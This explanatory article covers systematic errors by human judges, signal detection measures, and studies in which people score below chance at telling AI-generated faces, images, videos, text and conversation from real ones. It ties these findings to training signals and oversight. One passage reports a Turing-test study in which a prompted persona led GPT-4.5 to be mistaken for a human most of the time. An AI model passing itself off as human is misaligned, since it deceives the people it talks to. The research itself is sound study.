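# When human judges are systematically wrong rather than merely noisy

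## What is the difference between a noisy judge and a systematically wrong one?

People evaluate much of what AI systems produce. They pick the better of two answers, decide whether a photograph came from a camera or a model, or read code and say whether it will run. Developers train models on these judgments, and researchers use them to test models and check their work. A judge is anyone who evaluates an output, and a rater is a judge who is paid to label data for training or testing. Some of the mistakes judges make differ from person to person and mostly cancel when their judgments are averaged. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, and in bad cases these make judges less accurate than a coin flip.

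### Noise and systematic error

Olivier Sibony, who wrote *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, gives an example in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Several people estimate how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. They all underestimate, but no two give the same figure. The average amount by which they underestimate the time is the systematic error, and the scatter of their guesses around the average guess is the noise.

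In an invented example, a kitchen job takes ten weeks, and five people guess five, six, seven, eight and nine. Their average is seven, so the systematic error is three weeks. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, who calls systematic error "bias", told Nesterak that the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Here the squared errors are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, which average 11. Systematic error contributes 9 and noise the other 2. Averaging a thousand more guesses of the same kind would remove nearly all of the 2 from noise but leave the 9 from systematic error.

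Systematic error makes the direction of the next error predictable, which noise does not. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with a shooting team whose shots all land off target in the same place, so one would bet on the next shot landing there too. Similarly, a sixth guess about the kitchen will probably also be too short.

Noise is much easier to measure than systematic error because nobody has to know the right answer. An organisation can run what Kahneman calls a noise audit, in which many people judge the same case independently and the auditor measures how much their answers vary. The audit can't detect systematic error, however. If five raters all call the same fake photograph real, they agree perfectly and the audit finds no noise. Agreement among raters is evidence of low noise, but checking whether they are right requires items whose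 answers are already known.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what one averages over. Sibony classes the fact that some managers give more generous performance ratings than others as noise, because generous and harsh ratings offset each other across many managers. But averaging ten ratings from the same generous manager does not remove the generosity. The errors that matter most for AI training and testing are those that go in the same direction across the whole pool of judges, because recruiting more people from that pool does not reduce them.

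### What "below chance" can mean

Many questions for judges have only two answers, such as "real" and "fake", and someone who guesses gets half of them right in the long run. Noise lowers a competent judge's score towards half, because random slips spoil answers that would otherwise have been right. It can push a score below half on a short test, but it does not keep it there over many questions. A pure guesser has about a 13% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of twenty, but over two hundred questions the chance of scoring that low a percentage is less than one in ten thousand. A score that stays under 50% across many answers therefore points to systematic error, although it still matters a good deal which answers went into the score.

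Sometimes the claim is about a single item that most people get wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They were wrong about this but right about many other things. Noise can help on an item like this. If a generated portrait looks authentic to the typical viewer but 30% of viewers call it fake, random variation between viewers may be the only reason anyone gets it right.

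The claim may instead concern one class of items, for example that people miss most of the fakes. This may only mean that they rarely answer "fake". A score on one class of items cannot separate what judges perceive from which answer they tend to give. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the opposite case in a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to each. The score is 100%, but a person with total amnesia who says yes to everything would get the same score.

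The strongest claim is that people score under 50% on a balanced test, one with as many fakes as real items. A judge who calls everything real, or everything fake, scores exactly 50% on such a test. To score reliably lower, a judge has to call real items fake more often than they call fakes fake. The test must be balanced because, if nine items in ten are fakes, a judge who calls most items real will score far below 50% even if they can tell the classes apart quite well.

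### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s, to separate what a judge perceives from what the judge tends to answer. Each item gives the judge a weaker or stronger impression that it is fake. Fakes usually give a stronger impression than real items, but impressions vary within both groups, so the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a criterion and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. The items don't determine where the criterion should be. A cautious judge sets it high, and so calls few real items fake but misses many fakes.

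Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from real items. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely impressions vary within a class. Researchers compute it from the judge's answers:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real items called fake)

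The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1 and 16% gives about −1. A judge who calls real and fake items "fake" equally often has a d′ of zero and cannot tell them apart.

The other number measures response bias, a leaning towards one answer whatever the item. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define it as c, the distance of the criterion from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. To get it, one averages the same two z values and flips the sign. With "fake" as the answer that needs strong evidence, a positive c means reluctance to say it. (Some authors leave the sign unflipped, so it is worth checking before comparing papers.)

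A judge who calls 30% of fakes and 10% of real items fake is right about 90% of real items and 60% of all items on a balanced test. The z values are −0.52 and −1.28, so d′ is about +0.76 and c about +0.90. The judge is below chance on fakes, but the judgments are still informative. On a balanced test, three out of four items the judge calls fake are fake, because the judge flags 30 fakes for every 10 real items. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, the judge would get about 65% right on each class.

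The table sets this judge beside others who also miss most fakes.

| Judge | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Right overall, balanced test | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed but reluctant to say "fake" | 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.76 |
| Cannot tell the classes apart | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the evidence backwards | 10% | 30% | 40% | −0.76 |
| The backwards judge, every answer reversed | 90% | 70% | 60% | +0.76 |

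The overall score is a better guide than the score on fakes alone, but it still mixes the ability to tell the two classes apart with the readiness to give one answer. Wixted compares someone who gets 84% right on both old and new items in a memory test with someone who gets 98% right on one class and 50% on the other. The second person's total is only 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means they remember equally well and differ in how readily they say "old".

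The distinction determines which remedy can work. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually caused by a change in response bias. In those cases, measures to restore perception would not help. Likewise, judges who all lean towards "real" make a systematic error that a different criterion would reduce, but judges whose impressions point the wrong way need a different remedy.

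### When d′ is negative

A negative d′ means that the judge calls real items fake more often than they call fakes fake. A judge who can't tell the two apart has a d′ of zero. The backwards judge in the table separates the classes but swaps the labels, so reversing all of this judge's answers turns 40% into 60%, which is better than guessing. In the extreme case, a judge who calls every real item fake and every fake real scores zero, although reversing those answers would classify every item correctly.

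Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative d′ values to sampling error, meaning bad luck in a small test, or to response confusion, such as pressing "yes" to mean "no". Both explanations make sense for a laboratory task with faint tones. With generated content, the judge may also be relying on a cue that points the wrong way. Someone who treats odd lighting on a face as a sign of a fake will be consistently wrong if the generator produces more regular lighting than real cameras do. Some studies of generated content have found negative d′ in groups of judges.

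Reversing a systematically wrong judge's answers shows that they contain information, but it is only sometimes a practical remedy. It works only if we know that d′ is negative, which takes gold questions (test items with known answers), and if the cue stays misleading on the new items. Reversing the wrong judge does harm. For example, the informed but reluctant judge also scores below chance on fakes. Flipping that judge's answers would raise the score on fakes to 70% but cut the score on real items from 90% to 10%, so the overall score would fall from 60% to 40%.

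### Why a forced choice removes response bias

In a two-alternative forced choice, the judge sees one fake and one real item side by side and has to say which is which. The judge picks whichever item seems more fake, so there is no criterion to set. A general reluctance to say "fake" doesn't affect the choice because it applies equally to both items.

The two formats can give quite different scores for the same perception. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent impressions add. Dividing d′ by √2 and converting back through the normal curve gives the expected share of correct choices. That share is about 70% for the judge with a d′ of +0.76, compared with 60% when the items come one at a time, and about 30% for the backwards judge. A forced choice removes the effect of the judge's leaning but not the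 effect of misleading evidence, so a forced-choice score well under 50% is hard to dismiss.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) shows that answers to a yes/no question can understate what people saw. Participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line appeared nearby without warning. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. In a later experiment, the researchers showed some participants no extra object, which let them measure response bias directly, and they found a clear bias towards answering "no" (c = 0.45). Each person contributed only one such trial, so the figures describe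 the group and not what any one participant saw.

In a forced choice, some people favour the left or the right item, and Stanislaw and Todorov's condition for using the method is that judges have no such preference. But the method doesn't assume, as d′ in yes/no tests does, that impressions of both classes follow normal curves of equal width. If real items vary far more than fakes, a judge who says "fake" only for the most extreme impressions may call more real items than fakes "fake", and so get a negative d′, even though fakes look more suspicious on average. The same judge would score above 50% in a forced choice.

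### Where AI developers rely on human judges

Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between outputs. For example, raters compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. Often a second model, the reward model, first learns to predict the raters' choices and is then used in their place. Human judgement defines what counts as better, and AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in the training signal.

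A human baseline is the score people get on a test, used for comparison with a model's score. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, propose giving AI agents the working files of finished research projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. The comparison depends on human judgement because the baseline comes from people's answers. A low human score may reflect a hard task, a response bias or a cue that misled everyone.

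Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided, such as code they cannot assess by reading it. AISI describes the common idea as reducing a hard question to easier ones that people can answer reliably, for instance by having two models debate and asking a person to decide who won. The procedure still depends on the person's verdict. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by AISI researchers, treats the human as a source that gives partly random answers to questions. The procedure can deal with noise by sampling that source more often, but when the source is systematically wrong, the procedure has to find different questions to ask.

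## When and why do people score below chance on generated content?

The clearest evidence that people label real and generated items the wrong way round comes from portraits. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had 315 people sort photographs of real people from faces made with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The participants were right 48.2% of the time, which looks like guessing.

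### Faces

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) split the same data by race. Participants called 69.5% of the White AI faces human but only 52.2% of the real White faces, so they were right about 41% of the time on White faces (d′ = −0.59). Judging generated items real more often than real items is called hyperrealism. On the other faces participants were guessing, and called 50.5% of the AI faces and 51.3% of the real ones human. White faces made up a quarter of the set, so the overall average nearly hid the effect.

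Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 White American adults. Each judged 50 AI faces and 50 real ones, all White, and said "human" to 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones. That is about 43% right on a balanced test, with a d′ of −0.49. The best participant reached 80%, so the reversal describes the group and not everyone in it. (Those who missed the most fakes also tended to be the most confident.)

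People misjudged some faces far more often than the average face. The face they most often took for human, with 93% of the votes, was generated, and so were three of the next four. Four of the five faces they most often called AI were photographs of real people, and 90% of viewers got the worst of these wrong.

Miller and colleagues describe their task as a two-alternative forced choice, but participants saw one face at a time and answered "AI" or "human". The negative d′ could therefore come from unequal variation among the faces rather than from a reversal. A side-by-side test avoids this problem.

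Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ran both kinds of test with faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. They compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of remembering and matching faces. Some participants saw single faces and answered "real" or "not real", while others saw a real and a generated face together and tried to pick the generated one. The table gives the scores of untrained participants.

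| Untrained group | Fakes called fake (single faces) | d′ (single faces) | Right in the forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | +0.02 | 54% |
| Controls recruited online | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Controls from a volunteer database | 30% | −0.47 | 42% |

When judging single faces, all three groups were about equally biased towards answering "real" (c between 0.32 and 0.38). This bias explains why even the super-recognisers, with a d′ of zero, caught only 41% of the fakes. The controls had the same bias, but they also called fakes real more often than they called real faces real. The bias could not affect scores in the forced-choice test, yet both control groups scored reliably below 50% on the test as a whole.

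The controls scored 42% in the forced choice, which is closer to chance than the roughly 37% predicted by the single-face d′ of about −0.48. Seeing a real face beside the fake may have helped a little, or unequal variation among the faces may have exaggerated the single-face result. Either way, most of the effect remained with a different generator, different participants and response bias removed.

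However, people evidently score below chance on some sets of generated faces but not others. TechSpot reported on an Australian study in which 89 people of ordinary skill with faces did slightly better than chance. Gray and colleagues also found that their participants were better at telling real faces from generated ones when the faces were non-White, which agrees with Miller's reanalysis.

### How often whole-test scores fall below half

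Most studies of generated content find that people score near chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Their 34 estimates of accuracy range from 28% to 100%. Eight are reliably above 50%, one is reliably below, and the other 25 could be on either side.

Whether a score is reliably above or below chance depends on how its confidence interval is calculated. Most of the studies reported only pooled scores, so Ramos computed each 95% interval as though every rater had given a single answer. This is very cautious when each rater judged dozens of items. In one study, two expert poets both picked out the AI poem, but the interval for two raters runs from about 34% to 100%. In another, 20 university instructors recognised a machine translation 28% of the time. The original study found this significantly below 50%, but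 Ramos's interval reaches up to about 50%, so Ramos does not count the result as reliably below chance.

Gray and colleagues' forced-choice experiment, which the review did not include, shows how much the method of calculating the interval matters. Sixty-five online controls averaged 42%. Treating this as 65 single answers gives an interval of about 31% to 54%, which includes chance, so the result would have counted as undecided. But individual participants' scores had a standard deviation of only 15 points, which puts the group's average between about 38% and 46%, below chance. The tally of eight against one therefore probably understates how many groups differ from chance in either direction, though it is still good evidence that scores above chance are more common than scores below it.

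The only estimate below 50%, and the only one that meets Ramos's strict test, comes from a study of whether people could tell bots from humans among social media accounts. The study describes its 565 participants as performing at essentially chance levels, so even this case does not show a large failure.

The review also mixes different kinds of score. The 28% on translations covers machine translations only. To tell whether the instructors read the evidence backwards, we would also need to know how often they mistook human translations for machine ones. The same limitation applies to a 2026 study by Sarno and colleagues, in which 166 people scored below 50% on AI-generated faces. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, has a similar problem. It describes a large cross-country study from 2024 in which people were often "at or below chance level" across images,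 audio and text, but scoring at chance and scoring below it have different causes.

### Images and videos

People used to be fairly good at recognising generated images. Das's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Neither figure is below chance. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) also found 54% accuracy, among 165 people judging a deliberately difficult set of Midjourney images and photographs.

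An average over many generators can hide one whose images people usually mistake for real ones. Högemann and colleagues (2025), whose study is in Ramos's review, showed 104 adults photorealistic landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants recognised 63.7% of the generated images overall but only 29% of those from the model FLUX.1-dev, which is below chance for that class of items. Their judgements were reversed, with a negative d′ for FLUX images, only if they also called more than 29% of the real photographs generated.

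*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgments from a quiz run by Microsoft researchers. The more than 12,500 participants were right 62% of the time. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), they were right on 63% of the generated images but only 45% of those made with GANs, an older technique than the one behind most current image generators. If the quiz had roughly equal numbers of real and generated images, participants wrongly called about 39% of the real images generated. This is less than the 45% of GAN images they called generated, so they could still tell the two apart slightly better than chance.

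The same is true of recent video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 clips of real wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which continued the scene. Twenty reviewers then labelled real and generated clips "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They correctly labelled 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones. They caught fewer than half of the clips from two of the generators, Kling and Seedance2.0.

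Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 18 real and 18 generated videos. The participants were right 60% of the time overall. They recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image as generated, but only 43% of clips made from a text description alone.

The next table shows how often people labeled items in these hard classes as generated, and how often they labeled real items that way. The d′ values are approximate and were calculated from the pooled shares.

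| Generated items | Called generated | Real items called generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance2.0 videos (Liang and colleagues) | 41% | 23% | +0.5 |
| Kling videos (Liang and colleagues) | 45% | 23% | +0.6 |
| Text-to-video clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | +0.2 |
| GAN images (PetaPixel) | 45% | about 39% | +0.2 |

In every row, people miss most of the fakes, but their answers still carry information. The share of real items called generated ranges from 23% to 39%, so the 29% for FLUX could be above or below the matching rate for real items.

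These averages may hide reversals in smaller groups of items. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers judged about 52% of the real nature footage to be generated. They recognised 43% of text-to-video clips overall but 55% in the film theme, which implies only about 37% across the other two themes, nature and history. Viewers may well have tended to mistake real nature scenes for generated ones and generated ones for real. But each combination of technique and theme had only two generated clips, so a single convincing clip could produce this result. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general tendency to answer "AI", but their own averages show a slight tendency to answer "real", since viewers were right on 64% of real clips and about 57% of generated ones.

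Liang and colleagues have better evidence about single items. Three reviewers saw each of about 16,000 generated videos, and 1,080 videos fooled all three. Some would do so by luck, so the researchers showed each of the 1,080 to two new reviewers. Both called the video real in 633 cases, or 59%, so at least that share of the new judgments were wrong. Luck in the first round can't explain this, because the new reviewers hadn't helped choose the videos. People were below chance on this group of videos but above chance on the whole collection.

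### Text, poems and conversation

People have trouble with generated text too, but again some of the low scores are for one class only. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation written by language models, found that people recognised the origin of AI-written fake news 58.6% of the time, but of truthful articles by the same kind of model only 44.6% of the time. Participants seem to have associated falsehood with machines, which would make machine-written text easier to recognise when it was false and harder when it was true. The result would show a reversal only if they also called more than 44.6% of comparable human articles machine-written. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old by 2026.

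In one poetry study, people scored slightly below chance across the whole test. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that GPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, where guessing would average 50%, and they judged the generated poems to be human-written more often than they did the poet's own.

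The poetry result is statistically solid but small. With more than 16,000 answers, chance variation would move the average by well under one percentage point. But participants were right 46.6% of the time, so reversing every answer would raise their accuracy only to 53.4%. Most participants were not poetry experts, and the result may not hold for other poets or a newer model.

Judges scored furthest below chance in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of these trials. That corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9. Response bias can't explain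 the result because judges had to choose one of the two.

The judges scored far below chance against GPT-4.5 when its prompt told it to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, they picked it as the human only 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, far above chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time with the persona, which was not reliably different from half. The judges were below chance against only one model with one prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally below chance at recognising AI in conversation.

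### How people come to read a cue the wrong way

People who score reliably below chance must be picking up a real difference and misinterpreting it. Miller and colleagues looked for such differences in a second experiment.

The researchers asked 610 new participants to rate the same White faces. Each participant rated only one of 14 attributes, such as how familiar, symmetrical, memorable or well-proportioned the faces were. The researchers didn't tell participants that any of the faces were generated, and they excluded the 44 who guessed. They then compared the average ratings with the earlier participants' judgments of which faces were human.

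The comparison used a lens model, a method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that separates how an attribute differs between real and generated faces (cue validity, *v*) from how it affects people's judgments (cue utilisation, *u*). Validity is positive when real faces have more of the attribute, and utilisation is positive when people take the attribute as a sign of a real face. The attribute contributes *v* × *u* to their accuracy. A negative product means that people interpreted the attribute the wrong way round, and a product near zero means that it differed little between real and generated faces or that people largely ignored it.

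Proportions were the most misleading cue. Generated faces looked better proportioned than real ones, so *v* was negative, but people took good proportions as a sign of a real person, so *u* was positive. Generated faces also looked more familiar and less memorable, and people associated both qualities with real faces. Together, these three misread attributes contributed −0.67 to the correlation between a face being real and people calling it human. Attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting, which people correctly read as signs of a fake, contributed +0.37. The overall correlation was −0.41. The 14 rated attributes accounted for a little under half of this, leaving −0.22 unexplained.

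Averageness, often given as the reason people mistake these faces for real ones, played an indirect role. Generated faces were more average than real ones, so averageness could have helped participants identify them, but they didn't use it. They relied on related qualities, such as familiarity, which they wrongly took as signs that a face was real.

Miller and colleagues used the ratings to train a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It correctly classified 94% of the faces it had not been trained on. The raters were ordinary people, recruited in much the same way as those who had scored 43%. So people could see the relevant differences but did not know which ones indicated a real face and which a generated one. The program had an important advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the participants in the first experiment never found out whether they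 were right.

Miller and colleagues attribute the differences to how the generator learns. According to an influential theory, people perceive each face by how far it departs from an average face, and typical faces are easier to confuse and harder to remember. A GAN reproduces the most common features of its training images, so its faces cluster near the average. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, which would explain why the White faces it produced looked especially typical and why hyperrealism appeared only for them.

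It is less clear why people took good proportions as a sign of a real face. One plausible reason is that the rule used to work. Older computer-generated people often had distorted features, so someone who learned to look for distortions would go wrong once a generator produced fewer of them than real photographs contain. The lens model can't establish this explanation, or even that proportions caused the judgments, because the attributes were correlated with each other and nobody altered them experimentally. Studies of training give the explanation some support. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that directing people to the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy on generated faces.

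In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants couldn't tell the difference, but their answers weren't random. They tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these features did little to distinguish human from generated text.

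A cue unrelated to the truth keeps people at chance because it misleads them about as often as it helps. The researchers then made the cues misleading by selecting generated texts with more of the features people associated with human writers. Participants, still using the same rule, judged these texts human more often than texts that people had written. The persona in the Turing test may have worked similarly, by supplying the slang and casual manner that people expected from a human.

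Poetry readers may have made a similar mistake. Porter and Machery found that people rated generated poems higher than human ones for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They suggest that the generated poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

If misread cues are the cause, people won't necessarily fall further below chance as generators improve. A generator that matched real photographs exactly would leave no cue to misread, and d′ would be zero. The decline from 71% to 54% in Epoch AI's data is what one would expect as generated images become harder to distinguish. People score below chance when generated images exceed real ones on a quality that people associate with authenticity, as StyleGAN2's did with proportions. A later generator could correct this or make it worse.

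### Were the items picked to fool people?

Many of these experiments used selected examples rather than a random sample of the generator's output. Miller and colleagues used faces that had been screened for obvious flaws, such as extra faces in the background. Pavão curated the Midjourney images, and in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, designers generated several candidates for each video and kept the best. Such selection affects accuracy. Kellogg Insight describes an experiment in which people were much more accurate on uncurated generated images than on curated ones from the same prompts.

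Selecting the most convincing generated images can by itself push scores below chance. Suppose generated images look exactly as real as photographs, so a judge comparing one of each is right half the time. Someone then generates four images and shows the judge only the most convincing one beside a photograph. The judge will now be right only if the photograph looks more real than all four generated images. Each of the five is equally likely to look the most real, so the judge scores 20%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the person selecting the image and the judge won't agree completely on what looks real.

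Even mild screening could matter. Under the same assumptions, discarding the least convincing 16% of the fakes would lower a forced-choice score from 50% to 42%, which is what Gray and colleagues' controls scored. The reversals found for faces are small enough to make the objection a serious one.

Miller and colleagues give two answers. The first is that people who use generated faces, whether for research or for fake profiles, also screen them, so the screened faces resemble those that others will encounter. This is a good defence for estimating how often people will be fooled online, but it doesn't help much with how people judge a generator's typical output, which raters often have to do when they label training data.

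Their second answer is that faces of every race were screened, but only White faces were hyperreal. Screening alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, but it may still have contributed, since unscreened White faces might have produced a smaller reversal or none. It is somewhat reassuring that Gray and colleagues list no test of how real a face looked among their selection rules. They chose faces by apparent sex and race, and required one person per picture with nothing covering the face.

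Experiments that didn't select the most realistic outputs give mixed results. Liang and colleagues used about 97% of the videos that their nine generators could have made from the 1,830 starting frames, which left almost no room to choose the best. Their reviewers scored above chance overall, and d′ was positive even for the two hardest generators. But Porter and Machery took the first five poems that GPT-3.5 produced for each poet, and people still scored below chance. Jones and Bergen could not have picked the best replies because the conversations were live, although they did choose the persona. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from faces more than that from text, where people fell below chance on material that nobody had selected for its realism.

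## Do people know when they are wrong?

On items that mislead most people, people tend to be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. If a developer asked raters how confident they were in each label, kept the confident labels and had someone else check the rest, the labels kept for these items would tend to be the wrong ones.

### How to compare confidence with accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers group answers by the confidence the judge expressed and plot the share of correct answers in each group. A well-calibrated judge is right about 60% of the time when 60% confident and 90% when 90% confident. An overconfident judge is right less often than their stated confidence implies.

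For questions with two possible answers, the confidence scale often runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%, because someone who thought an answer was probably wrong would choose the other one. Judges who score below chance on a class of items will therefore be overconfident about it on this scale, even if they say they are only guessing.

Psychologists use the term "resolution" for how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It matters more than calibration to a developer deciding which labels to keep. Someone who gets 60% of answers right and says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. If another person says "95%" when right and "85%" when wrong, they may be badly overconfident, but the developer could find every mistake by looking for the lower number.

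Researchers also correlate confidence with accuracy, and the result depends on what they compare. A correlation across people uses each judge's average confidence and overall score to show whether more confident judges are more accurate. A correlation across items uses the average confidence and the share of right answers for each item to show whether a group is more often right about the items it feels sure of. Researchers can also check whether one person's confident answers are correct more often than their less confident ones.

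| Judge | Answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 58% |

Anyone who chose between these judges by their confidence would pick A, who is much worse. But both judges are more confident when they are right, so it makes sense to trust each judge's confident answers more than that judge's less confident ones.

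Meta-d′ measures this second kind of insight, which is how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It uses the same units as d′, which measures how well the answers themselves separate fakes from real items. Meta-d′ is roughly the d′ you would expect from the confidence ratings if the judge's confidence used all the information behind the answers. A judge who is 90% confident about everything has a meta-d′ of zero, however accurate the answers are. A negative value means the judge is more confident when wrong than when right.

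### Confidence about faces

Miller and colleagues also asked the 124 people they tested on White faces to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People who made more errors on generated faces were more confident (r = 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while those who made more errors on photographs of real people were less confident (r = −0.24). The researchers had expected errors to go with lower confidence, as they tend to in other tasks with faces, such as identifying a suspect.

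Each of these correlations compares people on only one class of faces, so response bias could produce both. If confident people said "human" more often, they would get more generated faces wrong and more real faces right without being worse at telling the two apart.

Meta-d′ is better evidence because it accounts for a bias towards one answer and for a general tendency to feel confident. It was negative for 59% of participants, and 51% had both a negative meta-d′ and a negative d′. Both shares are only modestly above what chance would produce. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, random variation would make meta-d′ negative for about half the participants, and with 124 people, 59% is only just outside the range expected by chance. About 74% had a negative d′, so if the two measures were independent, around 44% would have had both.

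People with a lower d′ also tended to have a lower meta-d′ (r = 0.48), as one would expect if answers and confidence come from the same impression. Someone who takes good proportions as a sign of a real person will feel surest about the best-proportioned faces, which are often generated, so a separate failure of self-knowledge isn't needed to explain why they are confidently wrong.

In another group, confidence was uninformative but not reversed. In the Australian study, James Dunn and colleagues tested 89 people of ordinary skill and 36 super-recognisers. The ordinary participants did slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers did only a little better than them, according to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* reports that the super-recognisers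 were more likely to be right when they felt highly confident, while the ordinary participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The super-recognisers tended to treat an unusually average, symmetrical face as a sign of a fake, which was correct for these faces. Miller's participants had not used averageness as a cue. A judge who relies on a valid cue will usually be more accurate when the cue is strong, and so has good reason to feel more confident then. The result also suggests that judges' confidence can be useful even if they are not much more accurate than everyone else, although super-recognisers are an unusual group to generalise from.

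### Confidence about videos

Judges who score above chance as a group can look well calibrated on average even when many of them are not. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 silent videos each of everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment. Half the videos were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and half were real recordings. Participants first estimated how many they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each video, they rated how certain they were of their answer.

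Participants were right 62.5% of the time on average, close to both the 61.9% they had expected and their average certainty of 63.7%. But they overestimated how they ranked against others by about 13 percentile points. The match between certainty and accuracy may be partly luck, because the certainty scale ran from 0% to 100% and some people who were guessing may have answered "0%" while others answered "50%".

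Participants' certainty varied much less than their accuracy. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time and 62% certain on average, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and 67% certain. A rater's average confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whom to hire.

Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the worst performers overrate themselves most. But some of it follows from the test being short. With 18 videos each, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual figure was just under 14, so luck could account for roughly two-thirds of the variance. Many people in the bottom quarter had bad luck, and they could hardly have known to lower their confidence because of it.

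Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to share each video with family or friends. The more their certainty exceeded their accuracy, the more willing they were to share. An increase of one standard deviation in this excess certainty, about 21 percentage points, was associated with a rise of about a third of a point on the scale, after controlling for the other kinds of overconfidence and for personal characteristics. Excess certainty was associated with more willingness to share videos that participants judged to be recorded, but less willingness to share those they judged to be generated.

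People plausibly act more readily on any judgment when they feel sure of it. The study can't establish this, because people gave all three answers about a video together and nobody manipulated their confidence. Excess certainty is certainty minus accuracy, so the relationship may come from certainty itself rather than overconfidence. Either way, it would be a problem when viewers confidently mistake a generated video for a recording, because they would be the most inclined to share it.

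### Why confidence follows the majority

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that answers people gave with absolute certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Summarising this result, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) add that participants were confident enough to risk money on their answers. Answers given with certainty were still much more accurate than guesses, so participants' confidence was too high but, on the whole, not misleading.

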